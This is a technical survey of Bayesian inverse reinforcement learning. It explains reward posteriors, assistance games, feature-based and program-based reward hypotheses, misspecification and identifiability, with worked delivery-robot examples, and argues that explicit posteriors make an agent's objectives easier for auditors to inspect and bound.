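# Explicit Bayesian reward posteriors as an auditable alternative to implicit objectives in AI agents

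## Reward functions, posteriors and what an audit asks of them

A Bayesian reward posterior is a probability distribution over what a person wants, computed from what that person does. Some AI agents hold this distribution as a separate component and use it to choose their actions. More commonly, developers train one large network until its behaviour scores well, and whatever goal that behaviour reflects is spread through the network's numerical weights and not stated anywhere. The two kinds of agent may behave identically in ordinary use, but the difference matters to outsiders, such as regulators or accident investigators, who want to know what the agent is pursuing and how much harm would follow if it were pursuing the wrong thing.

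### Rewards, policies and trained networks

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores. A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions, and the agent's objective is to collect a high total score. For a robot that delivers parcels in a town, the reward for one trip could be

reward = − minutes − w × (close passes to a pedestrian)

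The weight w is the number of minutes of delay that avoiding one close pass is worth. With w = 5, a 10-minute trip with one close pass scores −15, the same as a 15-minute trip with none. People can usually list what matters in a task like this, but it is harder to write down how much each thing matters relative to the others. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) therefore proposed learning from an expert's behaviour instead. Its example was driving, and its reward, like the robot's, was a weighted sum of known features. The unknown numbers that determine a person's reward function are the reward parameters, written θ. For the delivery robot, θ is w.

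A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions in each situation. To compare policies, researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average:

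V = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a given reward function and searches for a policy of high value.

End-to-end training adjusts the whole of a neural network policy at once. It uses a reward, but the finished network need not contain a copy of that reward. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant this way as a baseline for helping a player build a house in Minecraft. The network took in the state of the building site and output actions, and training increased the probability of actions that had led to more reward. In the basic version, no part of the network was meant to output which house the player wanted, so anything it had learned about houses could be inferred only from its actions.

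Language models complicate the picture a little, because their training often includes a scoring rule that one can point to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which output they prefer, and developers then train the language model to maximise

(expected score from the reward model) − λ × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

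The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Training therefore does have an explicit objective, but it is a large network that returns a single score, with no stated trade-offs between goals that a reader could check. The finished language model also runs without this network, and nothing guarantees that the model's behaviour reflects the same goal in situations that training did not cover. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) write in *The Alignment Auditor* that the preferences and goals which emerge from such training "are not explicitly encoded". Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that a model scored on single, highly rated responses has little incentive, when uncertain, to hedge or to ask the user what they meant.

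### From one reward to a distribution over rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Control engineers have studied essentially the same problem, called inverse optimal control, since Kalman's work in 1964. Stuart Russell (1998) introduced it to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, where he defined the task as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment.

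Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that Russell recognised this from the start. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal and so is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and treated the size of that set as the key difficulty. Their algorithms used a heuristic to choose from the set, picking a reward that separated the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

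A method that returns a single reward function discards the information that other reward functions also explain the expert's behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposes keeping them all and assigning a probability to each. The paper gives a small example in which the expert's preferred action leads by chance to one of three states. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the behaviour, so the probability has to be spread over all three explanations.

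The machinery is Bayes' rule. Write D for the observed behaviour. Then

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D)

P(θ) is the prior, the distribution over θ before anyone looks at the behaviour. P(D | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward θ would behave as observed. P(θ | D) is the posterior, and the denominator rescales it so that it adds up to one.

The likelihood needs a human model, an assumption about how people with a given reward behave. Ramachandran and Amir used an exponential form that has remained the standard choice, under the name of Boltzmann rationality:

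P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all actions a′ available to the person. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and β sets how reliably the person chooses them. As β goes to zero, the modelled person acts at random, and as β grows without limit, they always choose a best action, picking at random if several are equally good (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*).

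The original version also assumes that the person is trying to maximise total reward and follows a policy that does not change over time. Because the policy is fixed, the likelihoods of successive choices can be multiplied together. Under these assumptions, the method can handle fallible experts and work from a handful of observations, whereas part of the earlier work needed the complete policy as input. It also includes that work as a special case. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the algorithm from 2000 returns the most probable reward under their model, given a particular prior that favours rewards near zero. That algorithm does not report how uncertain the reward is.

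Inverse reinforcement learning has been used for route planning in Google Maps and for vehicles in heavy traffic, but Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this large-scale work generally learns a single reward estimate rather than a full posterior. Until recently, methods that kept the whole posterior worked only on small problems.

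### The delivery robot's first update

Suppose the robot's designers think w could be 1, 5 or 20, and give each value a prior probability of 1/3. The robot then watches its owner make a delivery on foot. The owner takes a 14-minute route with no close passes instead of a 10-minute route with one.

The slow route scores −14 whatever w is. The quick one scores −10 − w. The slow route is therefore better by w − 4, and with only two options the Boltzmann formula shrinks to

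P(slow | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w − 4)))

With β = 0.5 the calculation runs as follows.

| w | Prior | Score, quick route | Score, slow route | Likelihood of choosing slow | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | −11 | −14 | 0.182 | 0.061 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.333 | −15 | −14 | 0.622 | 0.207 | 0.345 |
| 20 | 0.333 | −30 | −14 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.554 |

This single choice lowers the probability of w = 1 from a third to a tenth, because an owner with that value would rarely walk four extra minutes to spare a pedestrian. The probability stays above zero because the human model allows for mistakes. The choice separates the two higher values much less well, since an owner with either one would take the longer route more than half the time.

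How far the posterior moves depends on β as well as on what the owner does. At β = 0 the owner's choice carries no information, and each candidate value keeps a probability of one third. If β is so large that the owner never makes mistakes, w = 1 is ruled out and the other two values get 0.5 each. The designers chose both β and the three candidate values, and the owner's walk gives no evidence that either choice is right. The posterior is only as good as these assumptions, but when it is explicit, they are at least a short list of numbers that someone else can look up and dispute.

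### Agents built around the distribution

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) built assistants that act on a posterior over rewards. In their model, a user picks a goal from a finite set, such as the dishes one might cook or the folders one might be looking for on a computer. The assistant sees the state of the world and the user's actions but never the goal. This model, which they called a hidden-goal MDP, is a special case of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The assistants substantially reduced users' effort in two game-like environments and a folder-navigation task.

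*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the situation as a two-player game between a human and a robot, now called an assistance game. The game starts with a state of the world and a reward parameter θ drawn from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the human's action and a_R is the robot's. A good pair of policies makes the expected discounted sum of these rewards large.

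Assistance games differ from plain IRL in two ways. First, the robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and infers that they want coffee. Nobody would want the robot to conclude that it wants coffee too. Second, the human is a player in the game. Fern and colleagues had modelled the user as part of the environment, following a fixed rule to carry out the task. In an assistance game, the human gains if the robot learns quickly, and so has a reason to teach it.

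The most useful result in that work for an auditor is Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' corollary that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's policy depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, meaning its current distribution over θ. The human's policy depends on these and on θ itself, which the human knows. Someone who knows the state, the belief and the robot's policy can therefore predict what such a robot will do and identify the estimate that led to it. The theorem concerns optimal solutions, which are very hard to compute for realistic problems, and it assumes that the two players can coordinate in advance. It shows that an agent can act on an explicit belief without any loss in optimal performance, but an auditor would still have to check whether a particular product does so.

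Russell brought the programme to its widest audience in *Human Compatible* (2019) and restates its three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences; it is initially uncertain what those preferences are; and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell was arguing against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. He argues that this model fails because people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly. Bajgar and colleagues interpret Bayesian IRL as a way to implement the three principles. In their reading, the prior represents the initial uncertainty, demonstrations provide the information, and a policy derived from the posterior aims to perform well under the person's unknown reward.

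Russell argued that this design would help people keep control of machines, because a machine that is unsure what people want has reason to defer to them. Whether the design is also easier to audit is a separate question, which depends on what an auditor would look for.

### Inspectable and boundable

An agent's objective is inspectable if an outsider can read the trade-off it acts on and the uncertainty about that trade-off. For the delivery robot, an outsider can open a file and find weights of 1, 5 and 20 minutes per close pass, with probabilities 0.101, 0.345 and 0.554. A town council that considers any weight below 10 unacceptable can see that 45% of the probability lies below its limit, and can object before the robot has hurt anyone.

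The uncertainty deserves as much attention as the estimate, because behaviour may not reveal it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that if an agent must commit to a policy with no more evidence to come, the policy with the lowest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward. The robot's posterior average for w is 12.9, so if it can learn nothing more, it will choose the same routes as a robot that is certain w is 12.9. Russell notes more generally that uncertainty about objectives can be averaged away like this, but that the equivalence breaks once further evidence about the objective is possible. A test track on which neither robot could ask questions or observe its owner would show no difference between them, but an auditor could see the difference immediately in the stored distribution.

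Reading the posterior is useful only under two conditions. θ has to be something the reader can understand, such as minutes per close pass, rather than a list of a thousand abstract coefficients. The planner also has to choose actions using the same distribution the reader sees.

The other property concerns the damage from being wrong. The regret of a policy, which Ramachandran and Amir call policy loss, is the value lost compared with the best policy under the person's true reward. Call an agent boundable if someone can limit this loss with a stated probability, that is, can give numbers ε and δ such that

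P(regret ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose the robot faces the owner's choice of routes again and must decide for itself. If it takes the slow route, it loses nothing when w is 5 or 20, which has probability 0.90, and at most 3 points, worth three minutes, when w is 1. If it takes the quick route, it loses 16 points with probability 0.55. Anyone with the posterior can work out these figures with simple arithmetic, and an operator could write them into a contract.

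Guarantees of this kind date back to the first such assistants. Fern and colleagues studied a restricted class of problems in which the assistant's offers can never hurt and the user always accepts a helpful one. They proved that the loss from using a simple assistant that looks only one step ahead, instead of one that already knows the goal, is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so the less uncertainty there is about the user's goal, the smaller the possible loss.

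All such figures depend on assumptions. The 0.90 holds if the owner's true weight is one of the three candidates and the owner chooses as β = 0.5 describes. If the true weight were 0.2, the calculation would have started from a false assumption. Testers can also measure an agent trained end to end by running it through thousands of trips and counting minutes and close passes. To turn those counts into a loss, however, they need to know how much weight to give a close pass, and the agent provides no distribution over that weight, so they would have to supply their own.

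### Two distributions with the same formula

The literature describes two posteriors over rewards, which are easy to confuse because their mathematics is nearly the same. The first, described so far, is the robot's belief about its owner's reward. The second is a belief that auditors sometimes hold about the robot's objective.

Bou and colleagues compute a distribution of the auditor's kind for language models. They take a model that RLHF has trained to avoid toxic text and a baseline model without that training, and give both the same prompts. Each pair of answers counts as one observed choice, with the trained model's answer as the preferred one. The reward is a weighted sum of features that a fixed encoder network extracts from the text, the prior over the weights is a bell curve centred on zero, and the likelihood of a preference is

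P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻))))

where o⁺ is the trained model's answer, o⁻ the baseline's, and α plays the part of β. This is the delivery robot's formula again, with answers in place of routes.

A second delivery robot might be trained end to end and store no beliefs. An auditor who saw it take a 14-minute route instead of a 10-minute one, and who started from the same three candidate weights and the same β, would compute the same probabilities as before: 0.101, 0.345 and 0.554. These would now describe the weight that the robot's own behaviour reflects, not what its owner wants. They would also exist only in the auditor's notebook, so correcting them would not change the robot's deliveries. If the first robot's posterior is wrong, the robot will act on the mistake, though an outsider may catch it by reading the file, whereas a mistake in the auditor's posterior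 only makes the audit report misleading.

A claim such as "the model has a posterior over rewards" is unclear unless we know who holds the posterior and whose reward it describes. External audits of trained models are valuable when no other method is available, but they have to infer the objective from behaviour, and Ng and Russell found that the same behaviour can fit many reward functions. If an agent has an explicit posterior, the auditor can read the agent's estimate of the human's reward directly instead of inferring it.

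The auditor can still use the same method on such an agent to check that it acts on its stored belief. With an average weight of 12.9 and no chance to learn more, the first robot should accept a 12-minute detour to avoid one close pass and refuse a 14-minute detour. If it regularly does otherwise, something other than the displayed posterior is determining its routes.

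## What the distribution ranges over: features, goals and readable trade-offs

A posterior can give probability only to reward functions in its hypothesis space, the set of candidates that the designers allowed for in advance. For the delivery robot, this set consisted of three possible penalties for a close pass, measured in minutes. Other agents hold distributions over neural network weights, finished goals, computer programs or English sentences. The choice of hypothesis space determines what an auditor can read and which rewards the agent could never arrive at, however much evidence it saw.

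### Weights on named features

The most common hypothesis space is the weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is a trajectory, the sequence of states the agent passes through. Each φ is the total of one feature along the trajectory, and the weights w are unknown. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The features that matter are the gripper's distance from a laptop, its height above the table, its distance from a person, and how upright the cup is.

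A single weight in such a list means little, because the trade-offs lie in the ratios. Suppose the delivery robot's designers put a weight on both of its features:

reward = − a × minutes − b × (close passes)

One close pass is then as bad as b/a minutes, which is the exchange rate the council wants to know. Doubling both weights doubles every score but doesn't change the exchange rate. The Boltzmann formula multiplies scores by β, so multiplying the weights by any constant and dividing β by the same constant gives identical probabilities for every human choice, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. For example, an owner with weights (1, 5) and β = 0.5 has the same choice probabilities as one with weights (2, 10) and β = 0.25.

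Designers therefore have to fix the scale before anyone compares weights. They can set one weight to 1, as the robot's designers did originally, or scale the whole list to length 1, which turns (1, 5) into (0.196, 0.981). The ratio is 5 either way. The ratio does depend on units, so if the robot counts seconds instead of minutes, the same preference gives an exchange rate of 300. The zero point is also arbitrary, since adding a constant to every trajectory's score changes no choice. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusts for both shift and scale before comparing recovered weights with the true ones.

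With named features, the prior is a set of statements that a person can dispute one at a time. Merker and colleagues start from a posterior computed from demonstrations and approximate it by a bell curve over the weights. They then sort the features into three groups, relying on a pattern described in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). Features that people attend to vary little from one demonstration to the next, while neglected ones vary widely. The robot keeps its estimates for well-taught features and replaces those for neglected features with a flat distribution. A language model uses the task description to pick out features that are probably irrelevant, and the robot concentrates their weights near zero.

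The robot then shows the person two trajectories, says which features it is unsure about, and asks which trajectory is better. In simulation, this prior outperformed the standard one by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both the prior and the explanations significantly improved the recovered reward.

A weighted sum cannot express a rule about order, such as delivering the milk before the parcels, unless someone has defined a feature for it. A single list of weights also describes only one person. If one member of a household would accept a close pass to save 1 minute and another only to save 20, their average describes neither. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) addresses this with a distribution over groups of demonstrators, each with its own weights. The method separated two simulated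 groups perfectly. With three groups, it found the right number but sorted the demonstrations less accurately, scoring 0.58 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

### Why an audit needs the joint distribution

A table with one row per weight and an error bar on each is a natural way to present a posterior, but it can badly misrepresent the full posterior. Each row shows only a marginal distribution, which is the distribution of one weight with the others ignored.

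Suppose the designers have not fixed the scale, and the posterior gives a probability of one third to each of (a, b) = (1, 5), (2, 10) and (4, 20). The exchange rate is 5 minutes in all three cases, but only the joint distribution shows this, because it records the weights in combination. Someone who reads the rows separately sees that a lies between 1 and 4 and b between 5 and 20, which would allow any exchange rate from 1.25 to 20 minutes.

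The same problem can arise even when the scale is fixed. Suppose a camera and a radar both count close passes, and they always agreed while the robot was learning. The owner's behaviour can reveal that a close pass carries a total penalty of 5 minutes, but not how that penalty divides between the two sensors. The posterior might assign a probability of one third to each of three pairs of camera and radar weights: (5, 0), (2.5, 2.5) and (0, 5). A reader who treated the two weights as independent would calculate a one-in-three chance that the total is below 5, although it is certain to be 5. The division matters when the sensors disagree. If the camera fails at night and only the radar registers a pass, the penalty could be 0, 2.5 or 5.

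An auditor should therefore first choose the quantity of interest, such as b/a or the penalty at night, and then compute its distribution from joint samples. They should also check whether any processing has removed information about which values occur together. For example, Merker and colleagues' edited prior keeps correlations among the well-taught features but sets those between the three groups to zero.

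### A hand-written reward as evidence

The two sensors were hard to tell apart because the training environment never separated them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for handling this kind of ignorance. Designers often write a reward with a few environments in mind, so the method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, just as IRL treats behaviour as evidence.

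Call the designer's true weights w* and the weights they wrote down w̃. The method first works out how a robot following w̃ would behave in the training environment, and records the average feature totals, φ̃. It then assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in that environment:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

The term w*·φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

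P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) sums the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written. Computing each term requires solving a planning problem, so the researchers either sampled a limited number of alternative rewards or treated φ̃ as if it came from β expert demonstrations and ran ordinary IRL.

Now suppose the designer never thought of lava, and the training environment contains none. The lava total is then zero whatever reward the designer writes, so the lava weight has no effect on the numerator or on any term of Z. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior. The robot therefore does not treat the omission of lava from its reward as evidence that lava is harmless. An auditor can also find features that the designer's evidence did not cover by checking which posteriors have not moved from the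 prior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in 2017 on small simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simpler versions, the robot had either a feature for lava or two sensors that agreed until lava appeared. In the harder versions, it had no lava feature and received 50 raw numbers for each cell. The robot drew sample rewards from the posterior and scored each step by the lowest value any of them gave it. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. Both robots did worse when the written reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake a lava cell for the target.

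Planning for the worst case also required the researchers to choose a zero point for the features. Adding a constant to a feature can change which option has the best worst-case score, although it never changes which has the best average score. In these maps, the average feature totals from training worked best as the zero point.

The experiment involved no human designers, and the robot's caution has a drawback, since it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also fails if the hypothesis space contains nothing close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the grid had encoded terrain as colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would have matched what the designer wanted. The idea does not depend on a weighted sum, however. The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a prior over rewards and a feasible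 way to approximate the posterior.

### Features that a network has learned

Someone has to name the features in all of these designs, which is difficult when the input is a screen of pixels. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) had a neural network learn features for Atari games by compressing each game state into 64 numbers. They trained the network so that these numbers would encode information such as which action led from one state to the next, how far apart in time two states were, and which of two demonstrations was better. They then froze the network and computed a posterior over a vector of 64 weights, scaled to length 1.

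The posterior is as explicit as the delivery robot's, but nobody can say what the seventeenth weight applies to. The pre-training also acts as a second, much less visible prior, because any reward that depends on something the 64 numbers leave out has zero probability. An auditor can still learn something by scoring whole behaviours. In the shooting game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a higher average predicted score than any of four partly trained players, although its real score was zero. Brown and colleagues suggested that the learned reward might add a little for every moment of play. The predicted scores for this policy varied enormously across the posterior, which revealed the problem.

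Labelling the features afterwards helps somewhat. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks a language-model reward into many features, each active on only some texts, and attaches a description to each. One feature, labelled "Guidance and support", has a weight of +0.00036. According to its description, a few of the texts that activate it do not quite fit. Even with a perfect label, the weight would not express a trade-off in any unit that people use. Weights on a language model's internal features, like those in Bou and colleagues' audits, have the same limitation.

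### Goals, programs and sentences

Many assistants avoid weights by holding a distribution over finished goals, such as a dish, a folder, or the building a Minecraft player has in mind. Readers need no technical knowledge to understand a statement such as "70% soup, 30% salad". The prior can depend on the situation. In the assistance game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the prior covers starting states and goals jointly, so vegetables already on the counter could make soup more likely. For any assumed human policy, either player can compute the robot's belief from this prior and the history of the game. An auditor with the same information could do the same and compare the result with the stored belief. But a list of goals does not express what a goal is worth, so a delivery robot that is certain of the address still needs a weight for close passes.

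Logical formulas can express order. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) computes a distribution over task rules that combine conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually happen, and subtasks that must happen in a certain order. For the delivery robot, a formula might require it to stay off the playground, visit every address, and collect the parcels first. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) uses the same template, and when the demonstrations satisfy both a strict formula and a looser one, it gives the strict one a higher likelihood. An owner who always visits number 3 before number 7 out of habit could therefore teach the robot a rule they never intended. An auditor could spot this rule because the formula is readable. However, a formula is either satisfied or violated, so it cannot express how long a delay is worth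 accepting to avoid a small violation.

Programs can combine order with scores. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games for a virtual bedroom full of toys. They collected 98 games and translated them by hand into short programs, acknowledging that some meaning was probably lost. One program rewards throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The games reused familiar parts but were also idiosyncratic. Five of the 126 distinct structures made up almost half of all occurrences, while half of the structures appeared only once.

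A prior over programs has to spread probability over an infinite set. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) describes the usual solution, which is to give each building block a probability and multiply the probabilities of the blocks in a program. If every block has probability 0.1, a program of three blocks gets 0.001 and one of five gets 0.00001. This favours simple rewards, so a reward with an exception such as "unless a child is near the kerb" starts with a lower probability, and the person needs to supply more evidence to establish it.

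A reward written as readable code does not always come with a posterior. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) infers a reward from demonstrations as Python code. A language model writes candidate programs, a score measures how well each one separates the expert's states from other states, and the model revises the better candidates after seeing their mistakes. On a simulated walking task, agents trained on the inferred code averaged up to 6,085 points, against 6,239 with the true reward. The search returns only the best program, so a reader can't tell how probable the alternatives were. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to weigh many programs, but they describe what a person does, not what the person wants. For example, a program that turns left at the bakery may predict a person's route perfectly without showing what the person gains by taking it.

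In a distribution over programs, differently written programs can compute the same thing, so one program's probability can understate the probability of its behaviour. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all programs with the same behaviour. If one reward is written as a single program with probability 0.3 and another as three programs with probabilities 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, the second reward is more probable, with a total of 0.45, although a ranked list of programs would show the first at the top.

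Sentences are the easiest hypotheses to read. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a language model receives a description of the scene and proposes goals for a robot arm several times in parallel. Goals that it proposes more often start with more weight, so its proposals serve as the prior. Bayes' rule then updates the weights according to how closely the user's joystick movements match the help the robot would give for each goal. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) similarly ranks written goals during a conversation. But a sentence like "tidy up carefully" doesn't specify its trade-offs, and the readable list depends on a network that nobody can inspect in the same way. The arm's system also tends to drop goals that the language model proposed only once, so an unusual goal may be missing before the user touches the joystick.

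### Checking and editing an inferred reward

People may be able to correct a reward if they can read it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) tested one way to do this. Its example is a car that has learned from drivers who stopped for pedestrians walking dogs. The data contain no dogs on their own, so a reward for stopping for people with dogs and a reward for stopping for people or dogs fit the data equally well.

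The method starts from a posterior computed as Brown and colleagues do and takes the most probable reward. A tester picks a familiar situation, and the agent reports its reward there and how much each feature contributed. If "dog" contributes little, the tester learns that the car may not stop for a stray, even though no stray appears in the data. If the tester rejects the explanation, the agent draws another reward from the posterior, and the tester says which of the two explanations is closer to the truth. When rewards are weighted sums of features, the update then removes every reward that conflicts with the feedback.

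Mahmud and colleagues tried this in five small simulated domains. In the dog example, the average result improved from −4.19 to −2.01, against a best possible −2.00. In a version of the lava grid, it improved from −7.72 to −2.50, the best possible. The results depended heavily on the type of explanation. Explanations that showed how strongly a feature counted, but not whether it counted for or against, worsened the average in the dog example to −15.6.

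They also proved that each comparison of two random explanations halves the remaining set of rewards on average, so seven comparisons would remove about 99% of the set. The proof assumes that the tester makes no mistakes and that the explanations are truly random. The experiments used 64 comparisons for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks, but did not measure how reliably people can judge such explanations. Passing the test certifies only the most probable reward, so an agent that plans with the whole posterior would need further checks.

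Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose maintaining the reward as a separate product. Standard IRL often alternates between improving a reward and training a policy on it. Their method learns a reward from expert data alone, without training an agent along the way, by scoring how closely a state resembles those in the expert data. An adjustable function converts that score into a reward. Engineers could edit this function, add corrective examples, or change the scoring network. In the proposed cycle, automated testers search for flaws, experts approve repairs, and regression tests check that nothing else has broken.

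This proposal comes from a conference track for new ideas. Its evidence is an illustration in a three-dimensional toy world, where an audit finds a wrongly rewarded region and a repair removes it. Malomgré and Simoens do not test their claims about easier editing, reuse across agents and greater safety. They acknowledge that methods that are easy to edit, such as comparing a state with stored examples, often struggle with complex inputs, while deep networks handle these better but may forget other things when edited. Resemblance to an expert also does not specify how much of one goal to give up for another, and the proposal does not require a posterior. Editing the reward does not by itself change a policy already trained on the old one, so the agent has to retrain or consult the new reward while it runs.

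### When no hypothesis fits

Ruling out wrong rewards helps only if the candidates include a right one. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the available candidates, even when every candidate is poor. Bobu and colleagues proposed a warning signal for this case. Their robot treats β as unknown and keeps a joint distribution over θ and β. If some candidate explains the person's behaviour well, the posterior favours that candidate with a high β. If none does, the person's behaviour looks close to random under every candidate, and the inferred β is low for all of them. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input. The method requires weights of a fixed length, because larger weights could otherwise have the same effect as a higher β.

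Twelve people guided a robot arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypothesis space covered efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the correct objective with confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, so when people tried to keep the cup away from themselves, it spread probability over all the candidates at low β, as intended.

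The signal failed for some people when the starting position changed. They were steering the cup away from themselves but also steered it away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. It did not detect that a feature for distance from the body was missing, because distance from the laptop happened to match it. Demonstrations that avoided the body but not the laptop lowered the robot's confidence, so more varied evidence can help.

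In a separate study, twelve participants pushed the robot arm to correct it while it moved. When a correction concerned something outside the hypothesis space, robots that estimated β came significantly closer to the desired behaviour than robots with a fixed β. The two did equally well when the hypothesis space included the right feature.

A richer hypothesis space only partly solves the problem. Bobu and colleagues warn that the more rewards a robot can represent, the more easily it will find one that fits a few observations by accident, and the more human input it will need to reveal the mismatch.

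## What human behaviour can reveal about a reward, and when the inference goes wrong

More observation usually narrows a posterior over rewards, but the inference can fail in two ways. The first is non-identifiability, where several rewards predict exactly the same behaviour, so the posterior stays spread over them however long the robot watches. The second is misspecification, where the robot's model of human behaviour doesn't fit the person it is watching, so the posterior can settle on the wrong reward. Misspecification is more dangerous for an auditor because the resulting posterior can look just like a correct one.

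### Rewards that unlimited data cannot separate

An observer who assumes only that people act optimally can never rule out a reward of zero everywhere. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model can rule it out, because the model predicts that a person chooses at random among actions of equal value, and an owner who takes the slow route nine times in ten is not choosing at random. How much behaviour reveals about a reward therefore depends on the model of the human as well as on the data.

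Another ambiguity survives even under the Boltzmann model. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, with Φ = 0 where the task ends. Then change the reward for each step from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping. Along any route, the potential added on arriving at a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, because the discount factor scales both equally. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every route from that state.

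Suppose a robot can reach a customer through the market or the park, and γ = 0.9. Let the potentials be 2 for the depot, 10 for the market, −5 for the park and 0 for the customer.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to market | −4 | +7 | 3 |
| Market to customer | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Depot to park | −6 | −6.5 | −12.5 |
| Park to customer | −5 | +5 | 0 |

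Under the original reward, the market route scores −4 + 0.9 × (−10) = −13 and the park route −10.5. Under the shaped reward they score −15 and −12.5. The park route scores 2.5 higher in both cases, so even a person whose mistakes follow the Boltzmann model would choose it just as often under one reward as under the other. But someone who read the shaped rewards one step at a time would think this person enjoys going to the market and hates going to the park.

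Different rewards can also lead to the same behaviour when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a short cut is equally likely to lead to an empty street or a crowded one. One reward gives 0 for the empty street and −10 for the crowded one, and another gives the reverse. Both average −5, so they lead to the same behaviour, even though they represent opposite preferences about crowds. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls any change that preserves such averages a redistribution.

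They worked out exactly what unlimited data would leave undetermined about the reward under the common models of human behaviour. One of these, maximum causal entropy, describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour random, so they find plans less attractive when every step has to go right. Such a person might take a direct train instead of a slightly faster journey with several tight connections.

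| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, showing every optimal action | The value of each state and how much worse the other actions are | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
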